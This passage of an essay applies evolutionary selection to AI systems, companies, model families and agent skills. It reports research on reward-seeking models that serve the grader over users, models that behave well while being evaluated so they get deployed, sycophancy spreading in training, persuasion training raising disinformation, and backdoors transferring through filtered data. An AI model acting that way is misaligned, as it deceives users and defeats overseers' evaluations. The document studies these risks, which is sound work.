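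Suppose a coding agent asks permission before it deletes a file, and this makes it miss the deadline on 2% of tasks. If the population starts with equal numbers of these cautious agents and agents that never ask, and agents are copied in proportion to the tasks they complete, the cautious agents' share falls from 50% to about 27% after 50 generations. The agents that replace them need not be hostile or deceptive. The effect depends on what the designers measure, and it disappears if they also give enough credit for asking permission.

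### Selection inside a training run

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) applies the Price equation to reinforcement learning. The population is every possible question-answer pair. A pair's fitness is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before the step.

Whether an answer flatters the user does not depend on which version of the model produced it, so for such traits the transmission term is zero and only the selection term remains. For example, if 30% of answers are flattering and a training step makes each of them 10% more likely, their share rises to 33%.

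Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model to answer four-option multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Every prompt included a suggested answer from the user, except in a control group. The training rewarded correct answers, regardless of whether the model agreed with the user. After 100 training steps, the researchers tested the model on questions with wrong suggestions. Models whose training suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. Models trained with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no suggestions, did not develop this tendency.

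The dividing line makes sense because suggestions that are right 25% of the time are no better than random guesses among four options. When suggestions are right more often than that, a model that is bad at arithmetic can earn more reward by agreeing with the user.

Soubki and colleagues call a trait a "hitchhiker" if it spreads even though the reward does not explicitly target it. By Godfrey-Smith's causal test, agreement with the user was more than a hitchhiker here, because following good suggestions helped the model earn its reward. The harm came later, when the suggestions were wrong. In their computer simulation, a purer case of hitchhiking, a trait with no influence on the reward still spread if it was more common among good answers. They compare this with a Soviet experiment begun in 1959, in which breeders selected foxes only for tameness and also got floppy ears and spotted coats.

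The equation accounted well for the changes. By the end of training, its estimates of how much the models had come to follow wrong suggestions were within about three percentage points of the measured values. In another test, on 15 features of a larger model's internal activity, predicted and measured changes at each step had a correlation of 0.98. But these calculations use the model's probabilities from before and after each step, so they can explain a change only once it has happened. They do not forecast the rest of the training run, during which the link between a trait and the reward may change.

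### Training on the messages that win

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models by simulating competition for an audience. A model wrote two sales pitches for the same product, and 20 customers, played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning pitch. They did the same for election messages and social media posts, with two models of about eight billion parameters and 1,024 training examples per task. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

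The messages competed within each model's training, and no population of models evolved over generations, although El and Zou describe the procedure as market competition. It changed the models' weights after one pass through the examples.

The trained models became slightly more persuasive, beating the originals in 50.1% to 57.5% of comparisons, depending on the task, model and training method. In a separate check, human participants preferred one trained model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

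Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, although El and Zou had instructed the models to be truthful. Disinformation in one model's social media posts increased the most, from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The exception was the other model's posts, where disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5% even though that model also became better at winning.

Some of the headline figures make the trade-off look more exact than it is. El and Zou report a 6.3% increase in sales accompanied by a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The first is a gain of 6.3 percentage points in one model's win rate under one method. With that method, the share of pitches that were misleading rose by only 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41%.

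The main comparison is between the trained models and the originals. Comparing the trained models with models trained on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the increase came from selecting winners and how much from training a model on its own output. Pilgrim and colleagues' control condition suggests that training a model on its own output could matter.

### Training that favours pleasing the grader

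A model can score well in training because it tries to help users or because it tries to satisfy the grader. Trying to satisfy the grader, called reward-seeking, is hard to detect as long as the grader gives high scores to the answers users want.

Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, change a model's beliefs to test whether it is trying to please its grader or its users and developers. If a model is trained on documents saying that its grader prefers a certain style of code and then starts using that style, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like the style too. The researchers therefore teach the model that the grader wants one thing and the users or developers want another, then observe which preference it follows.

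They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often. This is evidence that, even without competition between companies or models, reinforcement learning can strengthen a model's tendency to serve the measure of success over the people it is meant to help.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many different environments. Reward-seeking is one such strategy, because every training environment has a reward.

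A toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to a similar hypothesis. To see why the variety of training environments might matter, suppose that each training step doubles the weight of any way of thinking that earns a reward. Reward-seeking starts with a weight of one in a million and earns rewards in every environment. Each environment also has its own useful habit, which starts with a weight of one in 100 but earns rewards only there. After 20 steps in one environment, both weights have grown about a millionfold, so the local habit is still 10,000 times as common. If the 20 steps are in 20 different environments, each local habit doubles only once, to 0.02, while reward-seeking reaches about 1, which makes it about 50 times as common as any of them.

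This example assumes that reward-seeking works as well as the local habit in every environment. If it takes extra effort or fails more often, a variety of environments helps it less. Training can also reward good behaviour directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI use reinforcement learning to train traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction, and study whether these carry over to situations outside training. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting points for an unwanted trait, although that requires a reliable way to measure it.

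Selection within training and selection among systems can work against each other. If developers train 100 models, 50 of which become reward-seekers, and testing rejects 80% of the reward-seekers but none of the others, reward-seekers make up ten of the 60 remaining models, or 17%. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes models that pursue reward during training from models that aim to be selected for deployment, even if they get less reward. Tests that catch reward-seekers might miss models that aim for deployment, because those models have a reason to behave well while developers are choosing.

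### What simulated markets can and cannot show

Simulated markets can show that a set of rules is enough to produce an effect. Pilgrim and colleagues show that selection can make agents less accurate without anyone intending it, and their control condition helps separate selection from other causes. The control matters because chance has large effects in such small populations. Even without selection, about two-thirds of the original lineages had died out after 25 rounds.

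The experiments cannot show how strong these pressures are in real markets, because the researchers set the prices. In the market that charged for tokens, agents received full payment for answers that were wrong 90% of the time. Real customers might check some answers and refuse to pay for bad ones.

The experiment's figures allow a rough estimate of how much checking customers would have to do for careful agents to outcompete terse ones. A careful agent from the first market used 283 more tokens per answer than a terse one from the second, and its error rate was 84 percentage points lower. If tokens cost one unit each, the careful agent does better once the average penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 337 units. With a fine of 500 units for each wrong answer caught, customers would have to check about two-thirds of answers. With a fine of 5,000, they would have to check only about 7%.

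These markets also leave out much of what companies do. Pilgrim and colleagues' agents did not trade, negotiate or set prices, and they all ran the same model. Real developers can notice that short answers are often wrong and change their prompts before going bankrupt.

The customers in El and Zou's simulation made a single choice and never received the product. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone although the product description did not mention silicone. A real buyer who received a case made of something else could return it, leave a bad review or complain to a regulator. These responses would reduce the advantage of false claims that buyers can check, but would do less about claims they cannot check or harm to people who are not customers.

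The correlation between accuracy and token use may be more likely to hold in real markets than the size of the collapse, because it appeared in all three of Pilgrim and colleagues' conditions and seems to be a property of the model. Most AI services charge for tokens or limit them, so some pressure towards shorter answers is likely wherever errors are hard to notice.

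## What the record of companies shows

Companies compete in markets that no experimenter designed, and trade directories record more than a century of their foundings and closures. These records can be used to test the argument in Yudkowsky's *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* that companies inherit too little, and have had too few generations, to evolve complex features. Yudkowsky cited no data on companies, although economists and sociologists had already begun to collect some.

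### What spin-offs inherit

Most of the evidence on heredity comes from research on spin-offs, defined there as new firms that employees of an existing firm set up in the same industry, generally without keeping any link to their old employer. *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries* (Klepper and Thompson, 2005) reviews studies of cars, lasers and disk drives, and *The Evolution of Geographic Structure in New Industries* (Klepper, 2006) covers cars, tyres and televisions. *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances* (Phillips, 2002) uses an annual legal directory to trace law firms in Silicon Valley.

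| Industry | New firms traced | Share that were spin-offs | Resemblance between parent and offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cars, 1895–1966 | 725 | 20% | More successful parents had longer-lived offspring |
| Ohio tyres, to 1930 | 126 | 58% around Akron, 35% elsewhere | Offspring of leading firms survived longer |
| Lasers, 1961–1994 | 465 | About one in six | Most began with a type of laser that their parent made |
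| Disk drives, 1977–1997 | 153 | 26% | Parents with better drives had offspring with better drives |
| Silicon Valley law firms, 1946–1996 | 513 | 27% | Offspring of senior founders were most like their parents |

The leading firms in the early car industry, Olds, Cadillac, Ford and Buick, also produced more spin-offs than any others. Of the 13 spin-offs that went on to make leading cars, 11 came from these four. Car makers therefore met Lewontin's conditions, because they varied, the more successful ones produced more spin-offs, and those spin-offs tended to do well too.

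Spin-offs might also have resembled their parents because most set up nearby and benefited from the same location. But a good location should have helped every new firm there, and Klepper found that, among Detroit's new firms, only the spin-offs did better than their counterparts elsewhere. Buenstorf and Klepper (2009), in *Heritage and Agglomeration*, similarly conclude that Akron's cluster of tyre makers grew mainly through "organisational reproduction and heredity". Location mattered more in Italy. Morrison and Boschma (2019), in *The spatial evolution of the Italian motorcycle industry (1893–1993)*, found strong evidence of heritage, but also that motorcycle firms in the Emilia-Romagna cluster survived longer than those elsewhere.

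Talent is harder to rule out as an explanation. Klepper acknowledges that leading firms may have attracted the most capable people, who would have founded good companies wherever they had worked before. Parent and offspring firms would then resemble each other even though the offspring had inherited nothing from the parent.

Phillips made the most direct comparison. He matched new law firms with the firms their founders had left in the previous three years, and compared the areas of law they practised and their ratio of associates (salaried junior lawyers) to partners. On both measures, new firms resembled the founders' old firms more closely when the founders had been name partners, the senior lawyers whose names a firm carries, than when they had held lower ranks. The differences were too consistent to be chance, but Phillips does not report how large they were. He also did not compare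 the new firms with unrelated firms, so his figures do not give a heritability to compare with the 0.7 in the earlier example of height.

Founders also seem to have passed on weaknesses. Offspring of a parent firm that had recently failed were about twice as likely as other offspring to fail in any given year. Phillips infers that founders carry over their old firm's ways of working, useful or not. But a failing firm may also have had few clients for a founder to take along, and Phillips had no reliable data on clients.

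### Why the inheritance may not last

A cell that copies its DNA keeps the original, but a lawyer who leaves to start a firm takes skills and contacts away from the old one. Phillips found that a law firm's failure rate rose more than fourfold just after a member left to found a new firm, even after he allowed for the effect of ordinary departures. The rise was about sevenfold if the new firm practised in more than half of its parent's areas, and only about 1.5-fold if it practised in less than a quarter of them. Competition for the same clients probably explains part of this difference. Yudkowsky's remark that chief executives cannot split in two fits the law firms well, because senior people can carry a firm's character to a new one but move much of it instead of copying it.

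Phillips, like Klepper and Thompson, compares firms with their immediate parents, so these comparisons do not show whether a trait reaches a third generation of firms. Phillips's survival figures suggest that at least one inherited advantage fades. In their first six years, offspring had a 38% lower annual failure rate than new firms whose founders had not recently worked for a Silicon Valley law firm. After that, there was no significant difference. Law firms were most likely to produce offspring between the ages of 9 and 15, after this advantage had faded.

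A temporary advantage can still affect which firms live long enough to reproduce. At the sample's average failure rate of 8% a year, 61% of firms survive for six years. If the failure rate is 38% lower, 74% survive. This affects how many offspring a firm leaves, but it doesn't affect how closely the firm's grandchildren resemble it.

Founders also deliberately depart from what their parent firms do. Of the 13 leading car spin-offs, nine began with a disagreement at the parent firm about what cars to make or how to run the business. In five of eight laser spin-offs that Klepper and Sleeper examined closely, the founders left to develop a technology that their employer had decided not to pursue. *Entry by Spinoffs* (Klepper and Sleeper, 2005) still concludes that spin-offs inherit knowledge that shapes them at birth. The founders apparently kept what they had learned about making lasers but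 used it differently.

The history of disk drives shows how this can look like cumulative evolution. Between 1977 and 1997 drives shrank in five major steps, and spin-offs pioneered all five. Interviews with over 60 executives showed that leading firms had often built prototypes of the smaller drives, then dropped them because existing customers were not interested. The engineers who had worked on them left and sold the drives to makers of smaller computers. Each step built on earlier ones, but engineers had designed the new drive before the market could select it.

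The record also supports Yudkowsky's point about time. Car makers were most likely to produce spin-offs at about age 14. The American industry began in 1895 and few firms entered after 1925, which leaves time for about two generations of that length, or only six if each had taken five years.

New firms then stopped appearing, so car making no longer met Yudkowsky's condition that newcomers frequently make up a significant part of the population. Entry into tyre making had also almost ended by 1930, and entry into television making by 1955, less than ten years after it began. Thirteen of the top 14 television makers were radio manufacturers that had added a new product, not descendants of other television makers.

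Competition in these industries was nevertheless severe. The number of American car makers fell from 272 in 1909 to nine in 1941, about one in 80 of the 725 that ever entered. That survival rate corresponds to at most a little over six bits of information, even if survival depended only on a company's design. For televisions, where three of 177 American firms were left in 1989, the figure is just under six bits. Yudkowsky's guess that bankruptcy supplies a "handful" of bits was right for these industries.

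### Selection and learning in productivity figures

Spin-off studies treat a new company as offspring. A company can also succeed by growing, and economists have much more data on growth. They ask why an industry's average productivity (output for a given amount of labour or other inputs) rises over time. Existing firms may improve, more productive firms may take market share from less productive ones, or better firms may enter as worse ones close. Dosi, Pereira and Virgillito describe learning by individual firms and market selection as the two main forces in evolutionary theories of industry. Economists often call the contribution from learning the "within" effect.

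For firms that stay in business, this split matches the Price equation. Let a firm's productivity be *p* and its share of the market *s*, and define its relative fitness as its new share divided by its old one. If Δ means the change over the period, the equation becomes:

change in average productivity = Σ(Δs × p) + Σ(new s × Δp)

Both terms are sums over all firms, where s is a firm's market share and p is its productivity. The selection term, Σ(Δs × p), is positive when market share moves towards firms that were already more productive. The transmission term, Σ(new s × Δp), adds up the productivity changes inside firms, weighted by their new market shares.

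Suppose firm A has 60% of a market and a productivity of 100, while firm B has 40% and a productivity of 120. The average, weighted by market share, is 108. A year later each firm has half the market, and A has improved to 104 and B to 121. The average is now 112.5. Selection accounts for 2 points of the 4.5-point rise and transmission for 2.5.

In the Price equation, a firm that closes has a fitness of zero, so its closure belongs to the selection term. New firms are harder to account for, because the basic equation assumes that every member of the new population has an ancestor in the old one. Spin-offs could count as descendants of their parent firms, but other new firms need a separate term.

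Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, applied a similar split to American manufacturing plants from 1977 to 1987. Productivity, measured against all inputs together, rose by about 10%. The sources of this growth were:

- **Improvement within plants, at their original market shares:** 48%.
- **Shifts of market share towards plants that were already more productive:** −8%.
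- **Plants that improved and grew at the same time:** 34%.
- **New plants replacing ones that closed:** 26%.

In the Price equation, the 48% and the 34% both count as transmission, because both depend on plants changing. Transmission in plants that stayed open therefore accounted for 82% of the industry's growth, while selection among them slightly reduced it. The figures depend on the method. When Foster and colleagues averaged each plant's data over the start and end years, which reduces the effect of measurement errors, improvement within plants accounted for 65%, shifts of market share for 10% and replacement for 25%.

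Later studies of other countries found similar results. *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) found that learning within firms contributed more to productivity growth than market selection did in French, German, UK and US manufacturing. Another version of the study, *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth across US and Europe*, reports only a weak link between a firm's productivity and its growth in all four countries, though selection was stronger among small and medium-sized firms. *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence* (Secchi, 2010) reports that more efficient firms in Italy and France earned persistently higher profits but grew little or no faster. Owners of efficient firms may prefer to take the profits, or may be unable to find more customers.

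These results count against Metzger's assumption that competition for limited resources guarantees strong selection. But they may understate selection. Dosi and colleagues found that a change in a firm's relative productivity affects its growth more than the level of that productivity does. If a plant improves in 1978 and gains customers in 1980, the gain is grouped with those of plants that both improved and grew when 1977 is compared with 1987. In a year-by-year comparison, it would be classed as selection, because the plant was already more productive when its market share rose.

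Selection through entry and exit can be much stronger outside manufacturing. In a 2006 study of American retailing in the 1990s, Foster and colleagues attributed virtually all the growth in labour productivity to new shops that replaced less productive ones. Many of the new shops belonged to large national chains.

### Copying routines instead of companies

A common reply to Yudkowsky is that he chose the wrong replicator. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter (1982) gave the role of genes to routines, the regular ways in which a firm makes its products, hires people, sets prices or does research. In their models, a firm keeps its routines while profits are satisfactory. When profits fall too low, it looks for better routines by experimenting or imitating another firm. Profitable firms expand, so their routines come to govern more of the industry.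 Nelson and Winter called their theory Lamarckian because firms can pass on improvements they acquire during their lives.

In *Darwin's Conjecture* (2010), Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen treat the firm as an "interactor", a vehicle whose success or failure affects the routines it carries. They see a routine as a disposition that rests on the staff's habits, rather than as the behaviour an outsider observes. A firm might therefore copy a rival's product without copying the routine behind it.

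Eric Beinhocker, in *The Origin of Wealth* (2006), prefers to treat business plans as the thing that evolves, as did one of the commenters on Yudkowsky's essay. A plan combines technologies, ways of organising people and a strategy. People work out new combinations partly by reasoning and partly by trial and error, and successful plans attract more money and staff. In Beinhocker's theory, selection acts on parts of plans, which people can reuse in other businesses.

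How much of a rise in productivity counts as selection depends on what is treated as the replicator. Suppose an industry has 100 firms of equal size. Ten use a better production method and have a productivity of 120, while the other 90 have 100. Forty of the 90 then adopt the better method, and no firm's market share changes. Average productivity rises from 102 to 110. If firms are the replicators, the whole 8-point rise is transmission, because no firm gained market share. If methods are the replicators, the whole rise is selection, because the better method spread from 10 firms to 50 without changing. The finding that learning within firms outweighs market selection is therefore compatible with strong selection among routines. To tell how much of that learning is imitation, economists would have to record which practices each firm uses and where it got them.

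### When copies are too loose

One objection to this reply is that people copy business practices too loosely for the effects of selection to accumulate. Much of a firm's knowledge is tacit, meaning its staff can use it but cannot fully write it down. Klepper suggests that tacit knowledge made the leading car makers hard to imitate from a distance, and that their senior employees had better access to it. If so, a routine is copied best when people who know it move to another firm, which limits how fast and far good copies can spread.

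Routines may also be harder to combine than Beinhocker's theory suggests. Nineteen of the law firms Phillips studied had founders from more than one Silicon Valley firm. Their annual failure rate was about 2.4 times that of firms with a single parent, perhaps because the founders had to reconcile different ways of working. With so few cases, the difference was only marginally significant.

How much of a practice's benefit is lost in copying depends on what firms copy from. Suppose a new practice raises productivity by 20%, and each imitator gets three-quarters of the benefit gained by the firm it copies. If each firm copies the previous imitator, the fifth gains less than 5%. If all five copy the original, each gains 15%. A manual or a computer program can serve as the original, since it does not deteriorate however many firms use it.

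Large companies can achieve something similar by opening branches. The Strategic Management Society's *SMJ study highlights how new establishments of parent firms outperform spinouts* describes research by Natarajan Balasubramanian and Mariko Sakakibara, who used census data from 30 American states to compare new establishments opened by existing companies with new firms founded by their former employees. The companies' own establishments were larger, grew faster and survived longer. More accurate copying may be part of the reason, though the companies also had more money and time. Along with the figures for retail chains, this suggests that a chain's format is a better candidate for a replicator than a whole company. But managers at head office decide which format to copy, so the format's spread is closer to selective breeding than to evolution in the wild.

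### Penrose's objection

The economist Edith Penrose had challenged the whole comparison with biology decades earlier. In 1950 Armen Alchian argued that markets would favour profitable firms even if their managers acted at random. Penrose (1952), in *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm*, replied that animals compete because they multiply, whereas a firm enters a market because somebody wants to make money. Alchian's theory therefore depended on the human motives it was supposed to do without. Firms adapt to their surroundings but also try to change them. Penrose added that calling innovations chance mutations leaves them unexplained, although they are easy to understand as deliberate attempts to achieve something.

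In *Why Were Biological Analogies in Economics "A Bad Thing"?*, Levallois (2011) shows that Penrose also suspected such analogies of a conservative bias, like that of social Darwinism. This suspicion helps explain why she cared about the question, but her arguments do not depend on it.

Penrose's objection is strong against any theory in which new business ideas arise at random. It is weaker against Nelson and Winter's theory, in which firms search for improvements on purpose, because selection can act on designed variants too. But Penrose anticipated Yudkowsky's argument about bits by 55 years when she stressed how much people's intentions explain. The spin-offs that began with rejected ideas fit her view, because their founders had a new plan before they had a company.

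### Which claims hold, and for what

Yudkowsky's conclusion holds up well for whole companies. He may have underestimated how much a spin-off inherits from its parent, but there is no good evidence that the resemblance between them lasts many generations. The car, tyre and television industries produced new firms for only a few decades. In cars and televisions, the survival of so few companies supplied only about six bits of information.

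His argument about bits applies to written routines, but his arguments about inheritance and time do not, because such routines can spread unchanged without any firm founding another. To show that selection had designed a routine, researchers would have to find a complicated one, trace its parts through a series of firms, and show that each part had spread because it worked and that nobody had planned the combination.

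## Which conditions AI systems in use meet

Whether companies evolve depends partly on whether the replicator is the company or the practices it uses. AI systems raise the same problem, because people copy at least four different things:

- **A running copy:** a model at work on a computer, such as the one answering a particular user.
- **A file of weights:** the stored numbers from which a computer can start any number of running copies.
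- **A model family:** the models that a developer releases under one name, such as Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama, together with the versions that other people make from them.
- **An agent's prompts, memories and tools:** the text and code that surround a model and steer what it does.

Running copies are the weakest candidates. A computer starts each one from the file, so they do not produce one another. Any information a copy gains during a conversation is lost when the conversation ends, unless a program saves it. Running copies are therefore like most of the cells in an animal's body, while the file is like the line of cells that produces eggs and sperm. The other three units more plausibly meet some of Yudkowsky's seven conditions.

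### Family trees of almost two million models

Developers share models on the website Hugging Face, where others download and adapt them. Most adaptations are fine-tunes, which are models trained further on new examples, or quantised versions, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) drew family trees from the records of all 1.86 million models on the site.

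Models in these trees differ greatly in how much they reproduce. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations, but only two of its 18 direct offspring had offspring of their own. Most lines on the site are short, though the longest run to nearly 40 generations. Of about 191,000 recorded fine-tunes, roughly 41,000 had a known grandparent and 11,000 a known great-grandparent.

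Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance by treating each model's metadata as its DNA. Metadata is a short structured record of details such as a model's licence, languages and task. They turned each record into a list of terms, gave rare terms more weight, and calculated how much two lists overlapped. They also tried two simpler measures, and repeated all three on model cards, the longer documents in which developers describe their models. Related models resembled each other more than random pairs did, which meets Godfrey-Smith's minimal test of heredity. The resemblance generally faded with distance in the family tree.

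However, sibling models resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random copying errors would have the opposite effect. If two siblings each changed a random fifth of their parent's features, each would match the parent on 80% of features, but they would match each other on only about 64%. Laufer and colleagues infer that developers tend to make the same changes. Record-keeping may explain part of the pattern, because siblings carry the same tag naming their parent, and software often writes their model cards. About 30% of derivative models have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

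The changes had clear directions:

- **Licences** differed between parent and offspring in 15% of 320,065 pairs, and mostly moved from restrictive terms to permissive ones. Some of these changes may have broken the parent's licence.
- **Tasks** changed in 23% of cases, often from basic processing of text or sound towards generating or classifying content.
- **Languages** narrowed from many to a few, usually including English.
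- **Model cards** shrank to about half the length of the parent's.

Laufer and colleagues call these trends "drift", although biologists use that word for random change. They suggest the trends reflect pressure from markets and developers' habits. In the Price equation, such changes belong to the transmission term. English-only models could become more common this way even if they left no more descendants than multilingual ones, so the study does not show selection, though it is good evidence of variation and heredity.

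It is also weak evidence of how faithfully models inherit behaviour. If 15% of licences change in each generation, a licence has only about a 20% chance of lasting ten generations, but a licence is just a label, and the weights may be much more stable. LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning, leaves all the original weights in place and adds a small set of adjustments. When people copy a model's file without modifying it, the copy has exactly the same traits.

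### Distillation

A model can also acquire abilities from a model that is not its parent. In distillation, developers collect a strong "teacher" model's answers and train a weaker "student" on them. This is a form of horizontal transmission, because the student learns from the teacher's answers without inheriting its weights. Distillation can therefore connect model families that look separate in a family tree.

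AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, draws on more than 300 Chinese documents. In one project it describes, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train a Qwen model. Distillation can pass on selected skills this way, but not everything a leading model can do.

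In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale and in breach of the models' terms of use. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the companies extracted billions of tokens, and distillation is the core of their strategy. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, and a spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies use too (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). Prominent American developers, in turn, build products on Chinese open models, according to Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each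 other's models* (2026).

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and design. The advisory does not establish how much distillation contributed. Its list of models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released months after R1, so either the list covers later versions of DeepSeek's models or part of it is wrong.

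If the US official is right, a family's abilities are weak evidence of its ancestry, and individual skills are better candidates for replicators than whole families. The agencies also recommend that American companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, which would make this kind of inheritance less accurate.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student model, trained on another model's output, can pick up traits its developers never meant to pass on. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and train the student on the rest. In some cases, the student then names cats as its favourite animal much more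 often than it did before training.

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. In one of their tests, a student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers, up from 9%, but only if its system prompt was the same as during training. With no system prompt, the figure was 13%. The effect also disappeared when they adjusted all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA. However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced the effect in Pythia, a small research model, while adjusting all of its weights.

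Tang and colleagues also tested whether teacher and student have to be the same model. They counted a transfer when a student favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than every student in a control group did.

| Relation between teacher and student | Runs with a transfer | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
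| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfers occurred more often than expected by chance in every row, but they were far stronger between identical models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports weaker transfer between model families than within them.

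In Pythia, much of the signal lay in how often each number appeared. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers with the same frequencies, between 40% and 92% of the effect remained. A filter for mentions of animals cannot detect this signal.

More worrying traits can spread in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor (a hidden trigger for different behaviour) and a tendency to hack in a test environment for agents both transferred, though the results depended heavily on the exact set-up. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a teacher trained to misbehave passed some of this behaviour to a student through harmless-looking material, even after the researchers filtered it.

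These experiments show inheritance but not selection, since the traits did not have to help any model spread. They matter because developers may rely on filtering to keep unwanted traits out of the next version. Filtering is least reliable when the teacher and student are closely related, as when a developer uses one version of a model to train another. Unwanted traits are probably less likely to get through when a Chinese company distils an American model from a different family.

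### Which models spread

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 open language models, whose weights anyone can download. In January 2024, 1% of new fine-tunes and adaptations were derived from Qwen models. By February 2026, 69% were. Llama's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. Over those 25 months, the ratio of new Qwen derivatives to all others grew by an average of about 24% a month. This difference in reproduction is much larger than the 3% advantage in Yudkowsky's example.

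The ranking depends on what is counted, however. Qwen's models had 942 million downloads by March 2026, about twice as many as Llama's. But on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, the leaders in January 2026 were DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which processed 31% and 27% of the open-model text. Llama had dropped out of OpenRouter's monthly top ten, although people were still using it to make new models. A model can therefore have many derivatives even if few people run the original. Download counts are also imperfect, because automated tests may download a small model repeatedly, while a large company can download a model once and run thousands of copies.

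Success does not always last. *State of AI* (2026) reports that two DeepSeek models accounted for over half of open-model use on OpenRouter in late 2024, but no single model later had more than 25%. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI had 40% to 60% of downloads on Hugging Face before late 2022, after which the market became much less concentrated.

The traits behind a model's success are harder to identify. Lambert and Brand point out that even a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in use, because people tend to pick the best model available. They also credit Qwen's wide range of sizes and Llama's permissive licence. But a successful model's offspring can still do poorly. DeepSeek's V3.2 had far fewer downloads than is usual for a model of its size, even though V3 had been popular. OpenAI's largest GPT-OSS model had 17 to 20 times the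 usual number for its size, although its family was new to the open market.

### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

Users' attachment to a model can keep it in service. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5, and restored it for paying subscribers after they protested. According to OpenAI (2026), some wanted more time to move their work to another model, and some preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes that critics had called a version of GPT-4o so agreeable that it was almost sycophantic.

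OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Programmers could still use it for the time being (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026), and some business customers kept access within ChatGPT until 3 April. The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people liked the model, because it was no longer the default and OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers.

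Hendrycks predicted that companies would hesitate to switch off systems that people depend on. Users' attachment to GPT-4o kept it available for about six more months. Its style may last longer, because OpenAI says that user feedback shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led to new controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Designers could deliberately give that style to GPT-4o's successors, so the style could persist without GPT-4o leaving descendants.

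Customers who reward warmth may also spread flattery if warm answers tend to flatter, even though warmth is not selfish in itself. Similarly, breeders who selected foxes for tameness also got floppy ears.

### Prompts and skills that people pass on

Programmers now give their coding agents "skills", which are folders of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when they suit the task. Programmers share skills by copying them between repositories on GitHub, a code-sharing site. *GitSkills* (2026) counted 3.8 million skill files there in July 2026, with 1.88 million distinct contents, so about half were exact copies of another file.

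Seddik (2026), in *Skill Constellations*, used the dates of 2.19 million skill adoptions to infer which repositories had copied from which. One web design skill reached 972 repositories over 12 generations of copying. Most adoptions led to no further copies, and nearly all the copies came from a few repositories. The inferred family tree is approximate. When a record of the true source existed, the method identified it in only 27% of cases, and its errors usually picked out a large catalogue instead.

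Skills meet the condition of accurate copying well, but this sometimes preserves their flaws. Only 21% of copies were updated to match a later edit to their source, so a security fix seldom reaches existing copies. In Merkle's broadcast design, by contrast, one central change reaches every machine.

The link between a skill's success and its own features, which Godfrey-Smith calls its intrinsic character, is weaker than its number of copies would suggest. People mostly copy whole catalogues or bundles, so a mediocre skill can spread because it comes with a good one. People do improve skills deliberately, and *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) finds that many changes refine or complete them, while testing and security get much less attention.

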